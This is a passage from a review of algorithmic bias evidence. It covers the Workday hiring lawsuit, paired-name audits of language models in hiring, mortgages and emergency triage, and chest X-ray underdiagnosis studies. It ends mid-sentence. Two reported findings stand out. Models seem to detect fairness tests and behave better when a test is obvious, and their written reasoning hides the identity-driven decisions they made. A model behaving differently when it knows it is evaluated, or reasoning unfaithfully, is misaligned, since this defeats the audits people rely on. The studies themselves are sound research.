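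Lin's ruling of June 22, 2026 widened the case in two ways. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026) report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she allowed claims under California law because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. She also allowed a disability claim by Jill Hughes, which HR Dive described as based on asthma and cancer survivorship. Hughes alleges that hiring software can infer illness from proxies such as medical leave. Lin struck a new claim on behalf of Asian American applicants and a theory that Workday was liable for its own hiring, but only because the plaintiffs had added them without permission.

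### The dispute over the evidence

On May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler limited the evidence the plaintiffs could get. She ruled that Workday could keep its bias-testing data confidential because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. She also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant records, because the company had no legal right to obtain them on demand. She did order Workday to hand over reports on its own workforce, reasoning that the company uses the same tools as its customers.

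In *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias tests so that the results stay privileged. This is sensible advice for a defendant, but if many vendors follow it, the public will rarely see the most direct evidence of whether their models are fair.

On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify a class action, which would generally include everyone affected unless they opted out. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), relaying Reuters, reports that the plaintiffs allege harm to Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They argue that Workday trains its software on data about employers' existing staff, so the software reproduces past bias, which Workday disputes. They also argue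 that Mobley's degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, could have been a proxy for his race.

Workday replied on November 10 with two filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises. In one it opposes the class, and in the other it asks Lin to break up the age collective. Workday argues that two companies built the three features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on. It also says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people who joined.

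Workday also criticises the plaintiffs' statistics. It says their expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained contain no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. This is the defendant's description of its opponents' evidence. Neither Bot Mutiny nor BIN 1230 gives the expert's selection rates for any group, so we can't tell from them how large a disparity by race or sex the plaintiffs claim. If Workday is right about age, the claim that attracted 15,000 people still lacks a measured disparity, which is the first of the three things a claimant must prove.

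Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This undercuts the idea that a string of rejections is evidence of biased software, but it doesn't show that the software is unbiased. People join a lawsuit like this because employers rejected them, so their accounts would show rejections at both kinds of employer even if the software were biased. A better test would compare older and younger applicants' selection rates at the same employer before and after it enabled a challenged feature.

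Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. She will decide whether applicants can sue as a group, and can do so without settling whether the software discriminates. If she sides with Workday, people could still sue individually, though few could afford the statistical work.

The case also has little bearing on deep learning so far. Workday's description of Candidate Skills Match covers its inputs and outputs, which isn't enough to tell whether it uses a deep network. The complaint also mentioned pymetrics, the vendor whose models Bommasani and colleagues measured, but Workday told the court that its "Assessment Connector" only gives employers access to other companies' AI. The adverse impact found in pymetrics models is therefore not evidence about Workday's own features.

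### Student loans and the Apple Card

In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. Her office alleged that Earnest's underwriting model used the "cohort default rate", the rate at which a college's former students default on federal loans, and that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. It also alleged that Earnest automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status and failed to test its models for disparate impact.

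The first allegation, like the complaint against Upstart, concerns a model that judges borrowers partly by where they studied. A college's default rate may help predict whether a graduate will repay, but using it also penalizes reliable borrowers for the repayment records of others from the same college. Because Earnest settled, no court decided whether the variable was predictive enough to justify the disparity.

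In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. The complaint led New York's Department of Financial Services to investigate, and it examined the records of nearly 400,000 applicants in the state. In March 2021 it reported that it had found no unlawful discrimination by Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, though it criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency.

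Spouses who share their money can have very different credit histories, for example if one holds the accounts and the other is only an authorised user. A lender may legally take this into account. The finding is more convincing than the original complaint because the department had the bank's data on a large population. However, it means only that the bank did not break the law, not that women and men received equal credit. If women on average have thinner credit files, a lender that treats equal files equally will still give them less credit on average.

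### Amazon, and the lack of a medical case

Amazon's recruiting tool, probably the most cited example of biased hiring software, became public through a 2018 Reuters report rather than a lawsuit. According to ITPro's *Workday hit with claims its AI hiring systems are discriminatory*, Amazon had trained the tool on a decade of its own hiring data, which reflected a tendency to hire men. Reuters reported that the tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". Engineers made it ignore such terms but could not rule out that it would find other proxies, and Amazon abandoned the project.

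The Amazon case is good evidence of how a model can inherit bias from its labels, but weaker evidence of harm. Reuters relied on unnamed insiders, who said recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but also used other information. Nobody outside Amazon has measured how many women the tool affected.

No court or regulator seems to have decided a comparable case about a medical prediction model. After Obermeyer and colleagues published their study in 2019, New York regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary sold the software, and told it to show that the product was not discriminatory or stop using it. No public finding appears to have followed. Patients did sue UnitedHealth in 2023 over software that allegedly cut short their care, but they complained that they were wrongly denied insurance cover, not that groups were treated unequally. The lack of decided cases may be partly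 because patients whom a score ranks too low may never learn that the score exists, whereas job applicants at least know when they have been rejected.

### What lawsuits and studies can each show

Unlike a study, a lawsuit can settle who is responsible. Courts decide whether a vendor counts as an employer's agent, and Lin's answer could expose every company that sells screening software to liability. Courts can also take evidence under oath and order a company to pay or to change its practices.

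Lawsuits have serious weaknesses as a way of measuring bias, though. Plaintiffs are not a random sample of applicants, and a settlement can end the inquiry before anyone has established the facts, as with Earnest. The evidence also depends on how well the lawyers work. A week before their deadline, Mobley's lawyers asked for six more months. Lin then wrote, in January 2026, that they seemed to have been "asleep at the wheel", Law360 reported.

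Researchers with access to the data can study everyone the system scored and publish the results for each group. They can also test a remedy, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they trained models on different labels. But they usually need the company's permission, and they can't compel it to act on what they find. The Apple Card investigation had some of the strengths of both research and litigation, because the regulator could demand a full set of records and analyse them without having to win a case.

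### Disparate-impact law at the end of 2026

The federal government has largely turned against disparate-impact enforcement. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs agencies to give it low priority. In June 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion against the EEOC's guidelines. Neither the order nor the opinion repeals Title VII, which Congress amended in 1991 to include disparate impact, and private plaintiffs such as Mobley can still sue.

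The main federal rule in lending is Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and long recognised disparate impact under the name "effects test". In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing that test. State regulators can still bring cases under their own laws, whether or not the bureau has since adopted the change.

Some states have gone in the opposite direction. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Illinois has prohibited employers since January 2026 from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. Since October 1, 2026, Connecticut's SB 5 has barred employers from citing their use of an automated tool as a defense against a discrimination claim. The state's human rights commission may take anti-bias testing into account, but testing does not guarantee protection. A national employer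 can therefore face little federal enforcement but growing liability in some of the states where it hires.

### The case for and against liability

The best argument for disparate-impact liability is that a model trained on biased decisions can disadvantage a group even if nobody at the vendor or the employer wanted it to, so a claimant may have no discriminatory intent to prove. In *Mobley*, Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination in 2024, and Mobley's federal case would have ended there without disparate impact. Liability also gives companies a reason to test their models, although under Beeler's ruling they may not have to reveal the results.

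Opponents, including the Justice Department, argue that employers will protect themselves by adjusting their decisions until selection rates match across groups. The worry has some basis, because an employer whose model fails the four-fifths test despite equal error rates could defend the model as job-related but might find it cheaper to apply different standards to different groups, which Title VII forbids.

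Constellation Research, an analyst firm, raises a separate objection, that the plaintiffs are suing the wrong company. It argues that a vendor should not be liable while people make the final hiring decisions and each employer configures the software for its own needs. Lin holds that software can take part in a decision without making it alone. Her position is persuasive where recruiters never look at low-ranked candidates, which Bommasani and colleagues think is common among employers with thousands of applicants. It is much less persuasive where an employer switched the feature off or ignored its ratings, and Workday says the plaintiffs have not shown which of these situations applied to most of the people suing it.

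## Tests that change only a person's identity

Derek Mobley can't know how his rejected applications would have done under another name. Researchers can make that kind of comparison with a paired test. They hold a CV, loan file or patient record fixed, change only the details that reveal race, sex or another protected trait, and compare the outcomes. Most recent tests of this kind examine large language models, programs such as ChatGPT that write text in response to an instruction, called a prompt. These models are deep networks, so the tests bear directly on deep learning, unlike most of the evidence from lawsuits and systems in use. But their results conflict, even on which groups the models favour.

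### From job adverts to prompts

Economists first used the method on employers. In a 2004 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job adverts in Boston and Chicago with fictitious CVs, and applicants with distinctively White names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. A later experiment by Patrick Kline and colleagues found a 1.6-percentage-point gap between applications for similar jobs at the same employer. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) repeated this design with 14 language models in place of the employers.

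For each of 6,006 real job adverts, they created four pairs of invented candidates who were identical except for a distinctively White or Black name. The model saw one candidate at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the White candidate got a yes, c the number in which only the Black candidate did, and n the number of pairs:

gap = (b − c) / n

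For GPT-3.5, a 2023 model from OpenAI, b was 953, c was 443 and n was 24,024, which gives a gap of 2.1 percentage points in favour of White names. Both candidates got the same answer in the other 94% of pairs. GPT-3.5 also favoured men over women by 1.9 points.

### Language models as recruiters

Some screening software uses a language model only to match CVs to jobs. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the more closely a CV's numbers match those of a job description, the higher the CV ranks. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three of these models in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. They added names to 554 publicly available CVs, ranked them against 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and checked which names appeared in the top 10%. White names were significantly over-represented in 85.1% of tests and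 Black names in 8.6%. Men's names did better in 51.9% of tests and women's in 11.1%. White men's names did better than Black men's in every test that compared them.

These percentages count how often a gap was statistically significant, not how large it was. The results also depended heavily on the choice of names. To mirror the US population, Wilson and Caliskan had chosen White names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black men's names. When they used equally common names instead, the result reversed, with Black names favored in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. Much of the apparent preference for White names may therefore be a preference for common ones. Applicants with rare names would still be at a disadvantage, but a remedy aimed at race might fail to address the cause.

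Researchers who asked chat models to assess candidates got different results. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) took the files of 801 applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They made eight versions of each file, one for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes, and had eight models rate each version from 1 to 5. The models generally rated women slightly above men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates slightly above White ones, by roughly 0.2 standard deviations at most.

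An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 fictitious CVs from 0 to 100. They assigned names and qualifications at random instead of making exact pairs, which serves the same purpose in a large sample. Compared with White men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, White women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower. If an employer interviewed everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of candidates would get an interview. Black women's chances would be 1.7 percentage points higher than White men's, and Black men's 1.4 points lower. Comparing all Black candidates with all White ones would show a score gap of only 0.07 points, because Black women's higher scores largely cancel the penalty for Black men.

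The researchers later also tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3-70b. *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), their summary for the economics site VoxDev, reports that all five models scored women higher and most scored Black men lower than White men.

Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 models a job description and asked them to choose between two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, then swapped the names and asked again. Across 70 professions, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and all 22 favoured women. When the same models rated each CV alone, women's average scores were only negligibly higher.

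Pay is the exception to the pattern of models favouring women. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs and asked five older models to estimate a salary, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. All five models gave the male versions higher estimates in both roles, by 1.0% to 2.8%. But the versions also differed in wording, such as "technical lead" for men and "people manager" for women. A follow-up with 300 CVs changed only the name, title and pronouns. Men still got reliably higher estimates from three of four models in the ordinary recruiter's role, but from only one of four in the expert's.

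### Realistic context and a repair inside the model

Earlier researchers had found that a sentence telling the model not to discriminate could remove most of the gap. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, confirmed this in simple tests, then added the company's name, its location and text from its careers page, as a real employer might. The gaps came back even though the instructions against bias stayed in place. With details about Meta, the gap in interview rates for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o had gaps of 6 to 9 points.

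Whenever such gaps appeared, they favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Gaps of similar size remained after Karvonen and Marks deleted the language about diversity on Meta's page, which they had suspected was the cause. Asking the models to reason step by step removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's identity, so an employer would not have found the bias by reading it.

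Deleting names doesn't remove the bias either. Some models favoured otherwise anonymous candidates who belonged to an alumni network at Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those with ties to Georgetown or Emory.

Karvonen and Marks therefore tried to remove the information about race and sex from inside the model. At each layer, a language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Their method has four steps:

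1. Run the model on prompts that differ in race, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each entry by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length one. This gives a direction, u, along which the groups differ.
3. Find where each group's average lies along u, and take the midpoint, b.
4. When the model is in use, move every activation v to the midpoint along that direction:

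v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along u. If the two groups average 2 and 4 along u, b is 3. An activation at 3.8 then moves down by 0.8 and one at 2.3 moves up by 0.7, while everything at right angles to u does not change. The researchers repeated the procedure for sex and applied both corrections to every piece of text at every layer. Most fairness algorithms for conventional classifiers instead change the training data, the training process or the final decisions.

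The directions came from short artificial prompts, but the correction also worked on real CVs and realistic job details, usually reducing gaps to under 1 percentage point and always to below 2.5. It worked on the college test too, which is some evidence that the models had been inferring race from the college. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma-2, and 1.1 and 3.7 for the two Gemma-3 models. The method uses the midpoint because setting the position along u to zero had badly damaged the Gemma-3 models.

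An employer can make this correction only with access to the model's internal numbers, which the companies behind Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o do not give their customers. MMLU scores are also weak evidence of whether the corrected model picks good employees. The experiments covered only Black and White candidates and men and women, and nobody tried to undo the correction.

### Mortgages and emergency patients

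Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, took real loan applications, varied the applicant's race and credit score, and had language models recommend whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. The models recommended more refusals and higher rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical White applicants. The gap was largest for people with low credit scores and for riskier loans. A 2025 version, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, reports the same pattern across several generations of models, with race either stated or suggested by the borrower's name and location.

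Bowen and colleagues found that simply instructing the models to be unbiased was an effective remedy, but the hiring results of Karvonen and Marks are a reason to doubt that it would work as well in a bank's own, more detailed prompts. Bowen and colleagues also found that the models' recommendations agreed closely with real lenders' decisions when race was hidden. This suggests the models were doing something like underwriting, though agreement with lenders is weak evidence of fairness if lenders discriminate.

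Mahmud Omar and colleagues (2025) ran the largest medical test, whose results are summarised in the review *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions with the same clinical facts but different social and demographic labels, and collected more than 1.7 million outputs. All nine models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, and advanced scans more often for patients labelled as having high incomes. The models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for others.

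It is harder to tell who is better off in medicine than in hiring. A job offer benefits the applicant, but an unnecessary invasive procedure harms the patient, and so does missing a necessary one. The effects also vary by task. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models, found that one of them, Qwen, suggested transferring uninsured patients more often and giving women less pain medication.

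### Newer models

Of the 13 later models that Gao and colleagues tested, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points, and four had no reliable gap by race. Of the 12 also tested for gender, ten favoured women and two had no reliable gap. GPT-5.4-mini, which OpenAI released in March 2026, had no reliable gap by race or gender.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five recent models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3. They used 12 profiles each for hiring, lending and emergency triage, under 40 names, and asked for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four candidates. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found no statistically significant difference in any of their 36 planned comparisons between groups. The gap in shortlisting rates between Black and White candidates was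 0.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval that included zero. The models tended to rank the first-listed candidate higher, and a candidate's place in the list affected the rankings at least as much as race did.

These results are good evidence that large gaps by name are uncommon in recent models under simple prompts, but they don't exclude smaller gaps. Qwen3.5 was in both studies, and Gao and colleagues found that it favoured Black names by 1.0 point, a gap that could easily disappear in an average over five models. The lending and triage rankings were also less precise than the hiring ones. The prompts were short, whereas Karvonen and Marks found their largest gaps after adding realistic detail.

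Models may also behave better when a test is obvious. When shown four identical CVs under names of different races, the models always ranked them equal. When asked later what the request was for, they usually answered that it was a test of fairness or bias. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their ranking results on sets of CVs that also differed in quality. The models volunteered that these were fairness tests only 2% of the time.

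### Why the results disagree

The table shows who did better in each of the main tests.

| Study | Models | Task | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | 3 embedding models | Match CVs to jobs | White and male names; Black names when equally common |
| Gaebler and colleagues | 8 chat models | Rate teaching applicants | Women; most minority groups |
| An and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Score CVs | Women; White men over Black men |
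| Gao and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Decide on a phone interview | White and male names |
| Gao and colleagues | 13 later models | Decide on a phone interview | Black and female names, or no gap |
| Karvonen and Marks | Commercial and open models | Decide on an interview, with company details | Black and female candidates |
| Rozado | 22 chat models | Choose between two CVs | Women |
| Keita and colleagues | 5 older models | Estimate a salary | Men |
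| Bowen and colleagues | Several generations | Recommend mortgage terms | White applicants |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | 5 recent models | Rate, decide or rank | No reliable gap |

Gao and colleagues think the direction of the bias changed with the generation of model. Language models first learn from human writing, which contains old prejudices, and developers then train them further to behave acceptably. If this further training became stronger after 2023, it could have removed or overcorrected the preference for White and male names. The explanation is plausible, and the difference between GPT-3.5 and its successors is real, since every model received the same prompt and candidates. But GPT-3.5 was the only 2023 model in the study, and it behaved differently in other tests. It favoured women and minorities in the test by Gaebler and colleagues, and women but not Black men in the one by An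 and colleagues. OpenAI sold several versions under the same name, which may explain some of these differences but probably not all of them.

The task seems to matter at least as much. GPT-4o-mini chose women more often in Rozado's test but estimated lower salaries for them in Keita and colleagues' test. The salary prompts also contained gendered wording, so the two tests differed in more than the task. The format of the question can also magnify a preference. If two CVs are almost equally good, a tiny preference is enough to decide the choice, which would explain why Rozado found a clear gap in choices and almost none in ratings. However, Vohra and Ravikiran, who allowed ties, found no such difference between ratings and rankings.

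Rewording the prompt has had less effect. Gaebler and colleagues rephrased their prompts, added official guidance against discrimination and moved the job to a mostly White district in West Virginia, but GPT-3.5 still favoured women and minorities. An and colleagues' results also held when they added real job adverts, with and without an equal-opportunity statement. Company details had a much larger effect in Karvonen and Marks's experiments, and nobody has fully explained why.

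Results also depend on how a test signals identity. Wilson and Caliskan's result reversed when they changed which names they used, and Rozado found a stronger preference for women after adding a line that stated each candidate's sex. But Bowen and colleagues found that Black borrowers did worse whether the application stated their race or only hinted at it, so the kind of signal can't by itself explain why lending differs from hiring.

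No single explanation fits every row of the table, so an employer or bank can't rely on a published result for language models in general, or even for the model it uses. It would have to test its own prompts on its own task.

Most of the gaps are also small by the standards of employment law. In An and colleagues' scores, the widest gap at the cutoff of 80 was between Black women and Black men, at about 3.1 percentage points. With roughly 35% of candidates passing, the ratio of pass rates is about 0.92, well above the 0.8 required by the four-fifths test. But when candidates differ only by name, even a small gap is evidence of unequal treatment.

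### What a paired test can miss

A name can suggest a person's education, income or citizenship as well as their race and sex, as Keita and colleagues note, so a model that marks down a name may be responding to class. They tried to make race clearer by adding memberships and languages to each CV. When they asked four models to identify the candidates' race, the answers matched the intended race for nearly all the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions but for only 8% of the White ones, where the models mostly answered that they could not tell. A gap between "Black" and "White" candidates may therefore partly reflect whether a candidate's race is stated at all.

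A paired test can also find no gap in a system that does serious harm. The health software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not use race as an input, so changing a patient's race would not have changed the score. Similarly, when Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues from the files given to GPT-3.5, the difference in selection rates between groups barely changed, and a simple program could still predict race and sex quite accurately from what was left. Paired tests measure only the effect of the details the researcher changes, and past discrimination may have shaped the rest of the file.

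*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly a million CV summaries by four models. The facts in the summaries were largely stable when the name changed, but the praise and criticism varied in the most extreme cases. In a simulated hiring process, this variation made decisions less stable without consistently favouring one group, so an ordinary fairness test that compares averages might miss it. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared CVs with and without names and found that one model rated an underqualified candidate lower when the CV had a name, whether Black, Hispanic or White. A test that compared only the named CVs could have missed this penalty.

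Most of these experiments also tested the model outside a real hiring process, with no recruiter to overrule it, no limit on the number of interviews and no later stage. A two-point gap in a model's answers could shrink if recruiters ignore them, or grow if many employers use the same model to screen the same applicant. The answers alone are not enough to tell which would happen, and none of these studies followed real applicants to a job offer.

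In medicine, patients whose files are otherwise identical may not always need the same answer. Sickle cell disease is much more common in people with African ancestry, so a doctor who thinks of it sooner in a Black patient with severe pain may be giving better care. Homelessness can be a good reason to keep someone in hospital. A difference in answers is a sign of bias only if the trait is irrelevant to the decision, which a clinician has to judge case by case. The review that summarises the work of Omar and colleagues reports that clinical reasoning and guidelines did not support the differences they found. That is easy to accept for scans that depend on income, but less obvious for urgent care for homeless patients, where the model may have been responding to a real medical risk.

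## Laboratory studies of inherited bias

Paired tests can show that a model treats two otherwise identical people differently, but not where in its training the difference arose. In a laboratory, researchers control the training, so they can introduce a bias, remove one or swap the data, and then compare the resulting networks. Because these studies use stored images and texts, they provide better evidence about what causes a bias than about how many people it has harmed.

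### Missed disease in chest X-rays

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained deep networks on X-rays from hospitals in Boston, Stanford and Bethesda. The three collections, MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and ChestX-ray14, hold 707,626 images of 129,819 patients. For each image, the networks predicted a list of conditions and a "no finding" label, meaning that none of them is present.

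The researchers counted a patient as underdiagnosed if the records listed a disease and the network predicted "no finding". With Y = 1 for an X-ray labelled "no finding", the underdiagnosis rate in group g is

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = g, Y = 0)

This is a false positive rate, where "positive" means healthy. In the Boston data it was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20, and those on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. Hispanic women had a higher rate than White women. The other two collections record only age and sex. At Stanford the rate was again highest for women and younger patients. In Bethesda it was highest for men and people over 80, though the figure for people over 80 is based on only 37 images.

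The groups whose disease was missed most often also had the fewest false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues infer that the networks selectively labeled these patients healthy, since random noise would have raised both kinds of error.

### The patients, the labels or the model

In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) reply that the experiment can't distinguish bias in the model from differences between the patients or errors in the labels.

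In CheXpert, the "no finding" label applies to 9% of Black women over 40 and 21% of Black women under 40. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an X-ray is clear equal the starting odds for that group of patients multiplied by the strength of the evidence in the image. The starting odds are about 0.10 for the older women (0.09 / 0.91) and 0.27 for the younger ones (0.21 / 0.79). A well-calibrated network that could infer a patient's age would therefore give a younger woman about 2.7 times the odds for the same evidence. With a single threshold, which the study used, it would wrongly clear more of the younger women who were ill and raise fewer false alarms among those who were healthy. Random noise wouldn't produce this combination of errors, but the difference in how common clear X-rays are in the two groups could.

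Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, tested whether differences in age and disease explained the gaps between racial groups by resampling the test images until the groups matched on both. The gaps shrank but did not disappear. Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022), in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, had also objected to how the original study handled such differences.

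The labels are harder to correct. Suppose 100 patients in a group are ill and their doctors missed 20 of them. A network that repeats the doctors' mistakes will match the records, so its measured underdiagnosis rate will be zero when the true rate is 20%. A network that detects all 100 will appear to have raised 20 false alarms. Wrong test labels alone would make a good network appear to *over*diagnose the group, which is the opposite of what Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found. But a network trained on the doctors' mistakes might also miss patients whose disease the doctors had caught, which would produce the reported gap.

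The right remedy depends on the cause of the gap. According to Bernhardt and colleagues, developers can correct for a different mix of patients by reweighting the training data or adjusting thresholds, but relabelling is the best and perhaps the only remedy for mislabelled images. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues are wary of separate thresholds for each group because they require knowing each patient's group, are hard to estimate for small groups, and can reduce missed disease but cause more false alarms. They also argue that a higher rate of missed disease disadvantages a group even if the disease is rarer in it, which seems right from the patient's side. The gap is decent evidence that these networks would miss more disease in some groups, but much weaker evidence that they learned to do so from biased doctors.

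### Reading race from an image

The Bayes calculation assumes that a network can infer what kind of patient an image shows. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) showed that this holds even for race, which radiologists generally believe they cannot see in an X-ray. They trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race and tested them on images from other hospitals. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a network scores a random member of a group above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For Black patients, the AUC was between 0.96 and 0.98 on chest X-rays and 0.81 on mammograms, which came from a single hospital system.

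The researchers then tried to find out how the networks did it, and mostly failed. A model that used age, sex, disease and body build instead of the image reached an AUC of only 0.65. Removing the brightest parts of the image, such as bone, made little difference. In most cases one ninth of the image was enough. The networks even succeeded on images so heavily filtered that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were X-rays. However, training on data with diseases equally distributed lowered the AUC substantially, to 0.75.

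Ultrasound videos of the heart gave a different result in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*. Networks predicted age and sex accurately from the videos, but they predicted race less well, and worse still at another institution. The researchers concluded that the networks were guessing race from other characteristics that differ between groups. Race may therefore be easier to recognise in some kinds of image than in others.

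Gichoya and colleagues measured whether networks can recognise race when trained to do so. They also write that medical models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes by race, but their own experiments don't establish that, and they acknowledge that they found no new disparities in diagnosis.

### Shortcuts

A network could use race in a diagnosis through shortcut learning, relying on a feature that merely accompanies the right answer. Training rewards anything that lowers the error on the examples, even if it is unrelated to the disease. The review *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* describes several cases. A network that seemed to tell wolves from dogs had learned that wolves usually stand on snow. Another was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler, and a pneumonia detector had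 learned to recognise portable X-ray machines.

Suppose a ruler appears in 90% of photographs of malignant moles and 10% of photographs of benign ones. If the two kinds are equally common, a network that relies only on the ruler will be 90% accurate, and it will score just as well on test images from the same clinic. But it will classify every mole as benign in a clinic that never uses rulers. Relying on the ruler becomes a fairness problem if doctors measure suspicious moles less often in one group of patients, because the network will then miss more cancers in that group.

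A network can use a protected trait, such as age, as a shortcut. *Development of Debiasing Technique for Lung Nodule Chest X-ray Datasets* describes studies that reported extremely accurate detection of COVID-19 on X-rays. The COVID-19 patients in these studies were elderly, while the comparison patients were children with other viral pneumonias. A network could score well by distinguishing elderly patients from children, and it might then diagnose COVID-19 in any elderly person with pneumonia.

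### When encoding a trait leads to unequal errors

A network can contain information about a trait without using it. Its last layer combines the numbers, called features, that earlier layers extract from an image. Glocker and colleagues point out that two tasks can use the same features and still be independent, because the last layer can weight the features differently for each task.

Suppose a network reduces each X-ray to two numbers, a and b. Among equally ill patients, a is 1 higher and b is 1 lower in group 1 than in group 2, so anyone can tell the groups apart by calculating a − b. If the disease score is a + b, the two differences cancel and equally ill patients get the same score in both groups. If the score is 2a + b, patients in group 1 score one point higher than equally ill patients in group 2. If both groups have the same threshold for diagnosis, group 1 will then get more false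 alarms and group 2 more missed diagnoses.

More generally, let w be the weights of the last layer, and let μ₁ and μ₂ be the average features of equally ill patients in the two groups. The difference in their average scores is

w · (μ₁ − μ₂)

The trait is encoded if μ₁ and μ₂ differ. This difference shifts the average score only if it lies partly along w. Even when the averages match, the two groups' errors can differ if one group's scores are more spread out, as happens when the signs of disease are harder to read in that group.

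The usual way to test whether a disease model encodes race or sex is to freeze the trained model and train a new last layer to predict that trait. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* applied this test to models for chest X-rays, eye disease and skin disease, and found information about age, race and sex in all of them. The study, which also tests whether fairness corrections hold up at a new hospital, links stronger encoding to larger fairness gaps. But the new last layer has new weights, so the test alone can't show whether the original model used the trait to predict disease.

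Shortcut testing, the method in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, measures how strongly models encode a trait and how unfair they are, then checks whether the two change together. If the encoding changes but the unfairness doesn't, the trait is probably not the cause. Later research on large pre-trained models also treats encoding a trait and using it as separate questions, as in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, June 2026).

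A shortage of training examples from one group does not always make a model less accurate for that group. Larrazabal and colleagues found that the accuracy of chest X-ray models for each sex depended on that sex's share of the training data, according to *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*. But in *Does imbalance in chest X-ray datasets produce biased deep learning approaches*, a study of COVID-19 screening, the ratio of men to women made no significant difference. One possible reason is that the signs of some diseases look much the same in both sexes, so examples from one sex also help the network diagnose the other.

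### Planting a bias and adapting the model

A pre-trained model may already have learned shortcuts of its own. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, tested whether these survive when a developer adapts the model, a step known as fine-tuning. The core experiment had four steps:

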